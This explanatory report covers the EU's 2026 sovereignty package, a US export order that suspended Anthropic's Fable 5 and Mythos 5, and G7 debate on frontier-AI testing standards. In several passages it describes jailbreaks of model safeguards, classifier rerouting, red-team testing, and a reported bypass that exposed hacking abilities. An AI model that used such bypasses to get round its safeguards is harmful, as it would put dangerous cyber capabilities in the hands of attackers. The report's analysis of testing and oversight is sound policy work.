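The Commission published its package on 3 June 2026, after several postponements. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, as well as strategies for open-source software and for using AI in the energy sector. The Commission defines technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies, which goes further than being able to obtain and run them. It says it does not want isolation, protectionism or a break with foreign suppliers.

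The EU's cloud and AI act aims to triple the bloc's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Member states that are adding capacity would have to designate "acceleration zones" with simpler permits, much as France has prepared sites for investors.

The act would also sort cloud services into four "assurance levels". The criteria include who controls the service and its software suppliers, where the equipment and staff are, how the service handles the data that users send to AI models, and how good its cybersecurity is. Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an outside audit for levels 2 to 4. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been working on a certification scheme that could cover the cybersecurity criterion, but the EU has not yet adopted the scheme.

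Public authorities would have to buy at least level 1. Each member state would decide which public activities matter for public order, and authorities would have to use level 2, 3 or 4 for those. The Commission could recognise certain non-EU countries, whose companies could then qualify for level 3. Agence Europe describes the conditions as strict. The proposal does not include such recognition for level 4.

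These rules would have protected few of the people who lost access to Anthropic's models in June, because they cover cloud services for the public sector and leave private companies free to choose. A European cloud service at level 4 also could not offer Claude unless Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic would remain subject to American orders. The act addresses the problem more directly through its "frontier AI priority projects", to which the EU would give computing power so that European developers could build advanced models.

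In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) criticise the rules on public purchasing for treating dependence as a matter of information security, and argue that they will probably preserve the status quo. The Belfer Center (2026) at Harvard calls the package an important step but finds some provisions too cautious. By contrast, some foreign companies and organisations fear losing access to the market and consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

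The Chips Act 2.0 would support both chip production and demand for chips. Its largest project is a factory that would make AI and other chips at 3 nanometres and below, the most advanced class, for different customers. The National reported a goal of doubling the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The factory can contribute little to that goal because the Commission expects pilot production to start between 2030 and 2033.

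The European Commission plans publicly supported computing centres called AI gigafactories, each with the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. European companies, researchers and public bodies could use them to train and run models. In July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven, with €10 billion of public money, or about €1.4 billion each if all seven go ahead. Nebius plans to spend more than €8 billion on a single site in France, so private investors would have to provide most of the money.

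The Commission wants the gigafactories to be "immune to foreign interference". They would put computing power under European control but will need American AI chips until Europe makes its own.

### The money and the timetable

The Commission estimates that the package requires an extra €120 billion for chips, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud and AI programmes, including the gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. The total is €422 billion. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly targets for investment to attract. The Commission expects the private sector to pay for most of the data centres. The main source of public money would be a new European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028–2034, which was still a proposal.

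Under the first Chips Act, companies and governments announced investments of around €80 billion, of which about €52 billion was under way by June 2026. But the EU still made only about a tenth of the world's chips.

Both laws need approval from the Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers. On 11 November, members of the Parliament presented a draft report on the cloud and AI act, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The draft went further than the Commission by extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services. Connect Europe, which represents large telecoms companies, welcomed the draft's general direction but objected to that extension, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. By early December, neither law was in force, and only the gigafactory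 tender had begun among the measures described here.

### What leaders said before the summit

In the week of the summit, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners" (quoted in ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*). He was responding to the Anthropic order, with which those partners had just shown that they could cut off access.

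In a speech in Dublin on his way to Évian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". He told reporters that the Anthropic case showed the need to "build out and diversify". Lecornu's argument supports using European models, but under Carney's, a country could also secure access by using several foreign suppliers or by getting firm guarantees from one.

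Earlier in June, Carney's government had announced a plan to help "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Cohere already had a commercial version of this idea, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company wanted to extend its partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7, so that customers would own their models and data and have computing power in their own country. Cohere would profit from such arrangements. Its purchase of Aleph Alpha also shows that an alliance of middle powers can leave Europe with fewer AI developers of its own.

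Zach Meyers, director of research at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that the order had shown how Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". He described general anxiety about relying on other countries for strategic infrastructure and a desire to do something about it, "whatever that is". Governments at that point agreed much more on the problem than on how to address it.

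### The case against self-sufficiency

Europe would take a long time to become self-sufficient in AI. The Commission aims for enough data-centre capacity by 2035 and does not expect its advanced chip factory to begin even pilot production before 2030. AI models improve far faster than that. A European company that gave up American models in 2026 would immediately have worse tools, to avoid a cut-off that might be short or never come.

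It would also be expensive. Even if the EU found the €422 billion, that ten-year total would be only about a tenth more than the five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. Private investors have little reason to supply the money if customers prefer the American product, so governments would have to pay more or require customers to buy European products.

The United States also depends on Europe. American chip companies need machines made by European firms, and American software companies earn a large part of the €264 billion that the EU spends each year. If the US government cut Europe off, it would hurt American companies and encourage their customers to leave for good. *EU Policy Brief* (2026), by the chip industry's association SEMI Europe, reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure technology supply chains, in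 the same month as the Anthropic order.

Mutual dependence makes a deliberate and lasting cut-off less likely, but it did not prevent the June order. The dependence is also uneven, because access to a model can end within hours, whereas chip factories can keep using the European machines they already have. A European embargo would therefore take much longer to have an effect, and Europe would also lose one of its most successful industries.

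The Commission argues that companies are now choosing sites and signing long contracts for computing power, and that Europe will find it harder and more expensive to catch up if it waits. That is a good reason to start building, but it does not require Europe to replace every American product. A hospital could use the best American model for most of its work and keep a weaker open-weight model on its own computers for emergencies. The Commission's proposal takes a similar approach to the public sector, reserving the stricter requirements for activities that matter to public order.

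Reiners (2026) argued in October, in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, that Washington could also reduce Europe's fear of losing access to American AI. An American guarantee of access would cost much less than a new chip industry and could take effect much sooner, but Europe would still depend on the US government to keep its word.

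## The US order that shut down Anthropic's models, 12 June

### Mythos and its first users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and chose not to release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, including ones unknown to the software's makers, and at working out how to exploit them. Because defenders and attackers need the same skill, Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had tools of similar strength. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

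Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others. The early partners were mainly American, though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had access, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

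Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications, but did not name them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, eight of them European, including France, Germany and Italy. The expansion would bring the total to about 200 organisations, but each new one had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so the number of actual users on 12 June was probably lower.

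The US government approved a list of 111 organisations to join, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut the company off when the government asked. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The affair made security officials trust Anthropic less, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic offered a model of this class to the public.

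### The EU's talks on access for ENISA

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first users. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to get it access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of the month to request access. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

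ENISA had only been offered access, though some reports took this to mean that it already had it. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported that the two sides were still negotiating the terms. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Heise, citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks also covered how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European bodies used the model. The Commission could not compel Anthropic to grant access, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act had not yet begun.

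ENISA did not yet have access, so the June order took away only the prospect of it. The agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The earlier version would have asked developers for 90 days to examine a model (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

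The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold set with a classified test, and the director of the NSA would decide. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The period ends when the first of these partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, though Mitchell and Chatham House describe it simply as 30 days before release.

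Trump's order specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. It also left intact the powers that departments already had by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. So the department's order did not breach Trump's, but it imposed on one company the kind of licensing that he had just declined to create. The deadline for the voluntary framework was still seven weeks away.

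Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American business, and Anthropic went to court.

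### Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it says are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anyone could use Fable 5, where separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

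A jailbreak is a trick that gets past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak lets the user work as though the safeguards did not exist, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive.

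The company had only recently become confident in its safeguards. One week earlier, it had written in its Glasswing announcement that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found what they considered a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the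 next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Axios' source at the company said that at 1 pm Washington time, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning.

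The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 pm. The statement is dated 12 June, which confirms the date of the shutdown. Some sources give 13 June, probably because it was already 4 am that day in Évian when the shutdown took effect.

### What the order required

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order, an "is informed" letter. Such letters let his department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had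 no licence on the evening of 12 June, so in practice the requirement was a ban.

The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Under the long-standing "deemed export" principle, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose, but a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco does not. Citizens of allied countries were not exempt. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic also needed approval before offering the models to any user abroad.

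Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations allow the department to require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

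The regulation on military intelligence fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Belgians. Lutnick did not explain the worldwide scope or describe the threat in his letter. Anthropic learned from conversations with officials that the government had issued the order because it believed someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

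### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. It knew where many of them were and already blocked some countries, but blocking every user abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The company said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not check all their passports in an evening.

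Business customers made the problem harder. Many reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Anthropic may see only the customer's account, not the employee or client who is typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms that they might have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

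Each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### How access differs from chips

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department had already used "is informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Controlling access to a model works differently from controlling chips or model weights.

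| What the government controls | What a foreign customer receives | US practice before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware, which the customer keeps | Licences for advanced chips |
| Model weights | A copy of the model, which the customer can run independently | A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration dropped |
| Access | Answers to individual requests, while the model stays on the company's servers | No controls |

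Lawyers called the order the first of its kind because it applied to remote access. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

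Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends Fable a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or code, and so receives no controlled technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of answers, a technique known as distillation. But the regulations do not treat the release of a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. Lutnick's letter, however, covered the models as a whole and did not single out any type of answer.

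Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. But after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

### The security case

Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order. Rozenshtein reports him as saying that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a "cyber weapon" usable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos should go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen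 its own defences.

Anthropic's own warnings support part of this case. The company said publicly in April that these abilities were too dangerous for general release. If a jailbreak exposed them, foreign intelligence services would be among those most able to exploit it. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis for seeing such a risk. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, also thought the concern might be legitimate and saw no deliberate move against Europe.

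Anthropic and the government disagreed about what Amazon had found. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. She is the only outside expert known to have assessed the report. The government published no evidence of its own.

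Officials and Anthropic disagree partly about what to measure. Officials looked at everything the underlying model could do, which by their standard no other public model matched, while Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak had unlocked. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that the same question is decisive for future cases, because if any sensitive ability justifies control, even one that other models already have, then almost every frontier model qualifies.

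Even if the government had its facts right, the order was badly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works for Americans as well as foreigners, but the order would have let American criminals in the United States keep using Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because of the earlier dispute over the partner list, but they did not say so.

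### The objections

In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Cameron Kerry (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that the order undermined the administration's own strategy of getting the rest of the world to adopt American AI. He draws on his time as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, and people elsewhere understood that it applied to them. European customers and governments began looking for alternatives to American technology, and some of the distrust has lasted. Kerry thinks the June order likewise treated allies as adversaries. He wants Congress to pass a law on reviewing advanced models, and the government to work with allied safety institutes.

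Chatham House, a think tank in London, objects that the administration went from a voluntary scheme to a near-total ban and back in less than a month, which confuses companies and investors. It also argues that controls on valuable technology do not fully stop it from spreading, and that blocking a finished model does not slow development of the next one. Its third objection is that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allied cyber defenders leaves the United States less prepared for a crisis that crosses borders, such as a financial crash.

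The argument about spread is strong here because Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a control could at best delay the spread. A delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their software, but the order also took the model away from the hospitals, power companies and software makers that were supposed to do the repairs.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, is less sure that the critics have a better answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption, while loose ones let American technology reach China and Russia. He doubts that any technical fix will last and concludes that the United States does best by innovating faster.

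Others object to the procedure. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complains that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, then forced it offline within a day of a company's complaint. "Cleared" is an overstatement, because no approval process existed. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government, but this voluntary testing only gave officials information and didn't require them to approve or reject the model. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic gave several notices of the release date and heard no objection.

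Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected that Lutnick had acted without a transparent process or clear technical standards.

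### The weekend before the summit

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone with the administration, and by Sunday 14 June senior technical staff had arrived in Washington to meet White House officials. Sacks wrote that the problem should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

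Trump and Amodei were both on their way to the G7 summit in Évian. The order was still in force when the G7 leaders arrived on Monday, and the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June.

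## The leaders' lunch with AI executives and the proposal for common standards

On Wednesday 17 June, the last day of the summit, the G7 leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen AI executives. The official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The US order against Anthropic was still in force, and both Lutnick, who had signed it, and Amodei attended. By the end, the participants broadly agreed that democracies should set standards for frontier models, but they agreed much less on who would write them.

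### Who was at the table

The lunch lasted more than two hours, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. Journalists could not attend, so accounts rely on what participants and their staff said or released afterwards. Leaders of partner countries, including Egypt's Abdel Fattah el-Sisi and South Korea's Lee Jae Myung, joined the G7 members. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump brought Lutnick, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

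| Country | Companies |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta (Alexandr Wang), Salesforce (Marc Benioff) |
| Canada | Cohere (Aidan Gomez) |
| France | Mistral AI (Arthur Mensch) |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Domyn (Uljan Sharka) |
| Japan | Sakana AI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia (Victor Riparbelli) |
| India (guest) | Sarvam AI (Vivek Raghavan) |

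Sources differ on the number of executives. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that 12 technology leaders were invited, Politico counted 11 chief executives in the room, and the Associated Press wrote of "more than a dozen" AI bosses. Politico's figure may be lower because Wang is Meta's chief AI officer, not its chief executive.

France made sure that every G7 country had a company at the lunch. It probably wanted to present AI as an industry that the democracies share, at a time when Europeans were worried about American control of it. Seven of the twelve companies came from outside the United States, although most Western developers of frontier models are American. Macron had personally invited Altman, which Tech Policy Press' *G7 summit set to kick off amidst allies widening rift* linked to France's effort to appear as Europe's leader in AI.

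The hosts gave the executives treatment usually reserved for foreign leaders. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron sat between Amodei and Benioff. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed for photographs with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting leader normally sits. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman also met many of the heads of state separately and heard repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

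### China and the Anthropic shutdown

Politico spoke to or obtained notes from five attendees, who described a cooperative mood. Macron kept the public quarrels between Trump and Amodei, and between rival companies, out of the discussion. Trump joked with Altman at the start. He then told the group about an uncle who had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he also digressed about the ceasefire with Iran. Afterwards he called the meeting excellent and said of AI that "it's both great and could be bad".

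Concern about China did much to unite the group. China came up several times, according to one participant's detailed notes, partly because it has the energy supplies that the largest models need. Riparbelli said afterwards that everyone saw the need for the G7 and its allies to win the AI race against autocratic countries. Gomez told the leaders that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, so that China would no longer hold second place. According to Axios, Amodei urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments.

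This common ground is a problem for anyone who wants global standards. The G7 Research Group observed that the G7 had become the main forum between rich democracies and the leading AI companies, in a framework that excludes China, and that the Évian summit did not settle whether this framework could claim universal legitimacy. Chinese developers would have little reason to follow tests written by a group whose members want to outcompete them.

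Mensch told Politico that the Anthropic shutdown "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch. The participants talked about supply chains instead, and Mensch argued that countries' dependence on each other would keep the new economy stable. Altman came closest to the subject when he said OpenAI was an American company that would be governed by US law, while recognising the sovereignty of the other democracies. In practice, this meant that OpenAI would also obey an order like the one Anthropic had received.

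Macron did raise the matter at some point during the summit. When a reporter asked whether he and others had requested access to the Anthropic models, he said he had pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Trump said only that his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

### Altman's proposal

Altman was the first executive to speak, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*. He told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". He said technologists know a great deal about AI but have no "special wisdom about humanity". He expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. OpenAI released excerpts of the speech, which AFP reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

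He proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial expert analysis of their capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. Hassabis asked for something similar at the lunch, a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that there had been "really a coalescing" of countries and companies around such a forum. This is weak evidence of support, because OpenAI made the proposal and the other companies did not immediately answer Axios' questions about what had been discussed. Gomez gave a more modest account, saying that participants had discussed "a number of proposals" and that "the consensus was we need something". Lehane also said that Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired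 from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created the board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators. It relies on its members to carry out its recommendations and cannot force them to.

Lehane also expected the US to lead the process and hoped that the standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Both points matter for countries outside the United States. Altman went further in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing a US-led forum that makes the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Such a forum would control access as well as set tests. The proposal overlaps with the trusted partners scheme, another idea for giving selected allies access to restricted models.

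In the same article, Altman named global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the agency's inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little when a company trains a model in a data centre, so they would struggle to tell whether it was following the rules.

### What a testing standard would specify

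The Hiroshima code lists the risks that developers should test for before release, but gives little detail on how to test or what should happen afterwards. A standard would have to specify at least five things, and the case of Fable 5 shows what happens when some of them are left unspecified.

| Question | Possible content of a standard | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities? | Finding and exploiting software flaws, help with biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards against hacking, biology, chemistry and copying of the model |
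| Which method? | The tasks, the tools the model may use, the hours of effort, whether safeguards are on | More than 1,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak |
| Which threshold? | A result above which the model counts as dangerous | No agreed threshold |
| Who tests? | The developer, a government institute or an independent auditor | Anthropic, outside testers and government bodies, all voluntarily |
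| What follows a failure? | Repairs, a delay, release to vetted users only, or withdrawal | No rule; a government order three days after release |

Test results can depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone who stole or jailbroke it could get. This is partly why officials and Anthropic could disagree about the danger of Fable 5 without disputing any test results.

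The threshold raises a similar problem because it can be absolute, based on whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all, or relative, based on whether it adds to what people can already do with other models. Anthropic made a relative argument when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. That argument would not have helped under an absolute threshold, though the older models might have failed too.

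Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability, but no standard can enable them to prove that it lacks one, because they may not have found the right approach. A standard could still set how much testing effort is enough before release and who decides what to do if someone finds a problem later. None of the accounts of the lunch suggests that the leaders or executives agreed on any of the five questions.

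### Mensch's objection

Mensch was wary of the proposal because of who would run it. He told Politico that owning and enforcing standards is the way to become "unassailable" in other countries. He said American companies tend to argue, "Trust us—we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you."

A technical rule can favour one kind of company. If a standard required developers to watch for misuse after release and to be able to withdraw a model, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply, but Mistral could not for its open-weight models, which customers run on their own computers. The rule might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also remove a European competitor. Lehane's hope that standards would secure access strengthens the objection, since a country that depends on American models could hardly reject the standards that came with them.

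Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Europe also exports its own rules, because the AI Act applies to American companies that offer models in the EU. Standards written without the American developers would not cover most of the models they were meant for. His argument is a much better case for a share in writing the standards than for having no standards.

Riparbelli was more favourable. He thought standards would probably have the "highest impact" of the ideas under discussion and would be "the most realistic to agree on". His company, Synthesia, makes AI video and would probably face few of the tests. But his view that standards were politically realistic was reasonable, because the US had refused in May to discuss regulating "industry players" but could support standards that it led and that each country applied under its own laws.

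Macron announced after the lunch that the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards. Von der Leyen called for Europe and the United States to work together on AI.

### The Brookings reply

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published on 1 July, argued that governments should accept the companies' proposal with changes. It treated the offer as self-serving, since companies want the same rules everywhere because different national rules break up their market. It took Amodei's warning against splintering to be about this, whereas in Axios' account he was talking about democracies and their authoritarian rivals.

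Brookings distinguished technical standards from behavioural ones. Technical standards, which companies usually write themselves, describe how products work, such as how an AI model connects to other software. Behavioural standards would govern how AI companies treat those who depend on them. They might require a company to let application developers connect to its models, to give others access to computing power, or to undergo audits of its conduct. Brookings warned that if the G7 accepted only technical standards, companies would solve their own problem while governments only appeared to act.

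It set two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part in writing the standards, and the standards must be enforceable. As models it offered two bodies from finance:

- The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. Countries that do not comply may end up on a blacklist, which makes it harder for them to do business with foreign banks.
- The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Brookings credits the G7 with creating it after 2008, but central bankers had founded it in 1974. The stricter Basel III rules came after the crisis.

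These examples answer the common objection that G7 texts bind nobody. A non-binding international standard can become effective if national regulators write it into their own rules. But the main AI developers are American, so the US government would have to do most of the enforcing, and it had shown no wish to turn such standards into law. The EU could enforce them in its own market through the AI Act, but a developer might then withdraw a model from Europe instead of complying.

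The financial blacklist also differs in putting pressure on countries, while Brookings wanted the AI rules to bind companies. (Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.) Altman's version of the forum would also put pressure on countries, by withholding models from those that break the rules, but this would do nothing to restrain a careless developer.

### Hassabis and the financial model

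On 14 July Hassabis published a more detailed plan, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

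Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June allowed the government the same maximum. The new body would develop benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, then test those models for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that it would cover American and foreign models, both open and closed. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

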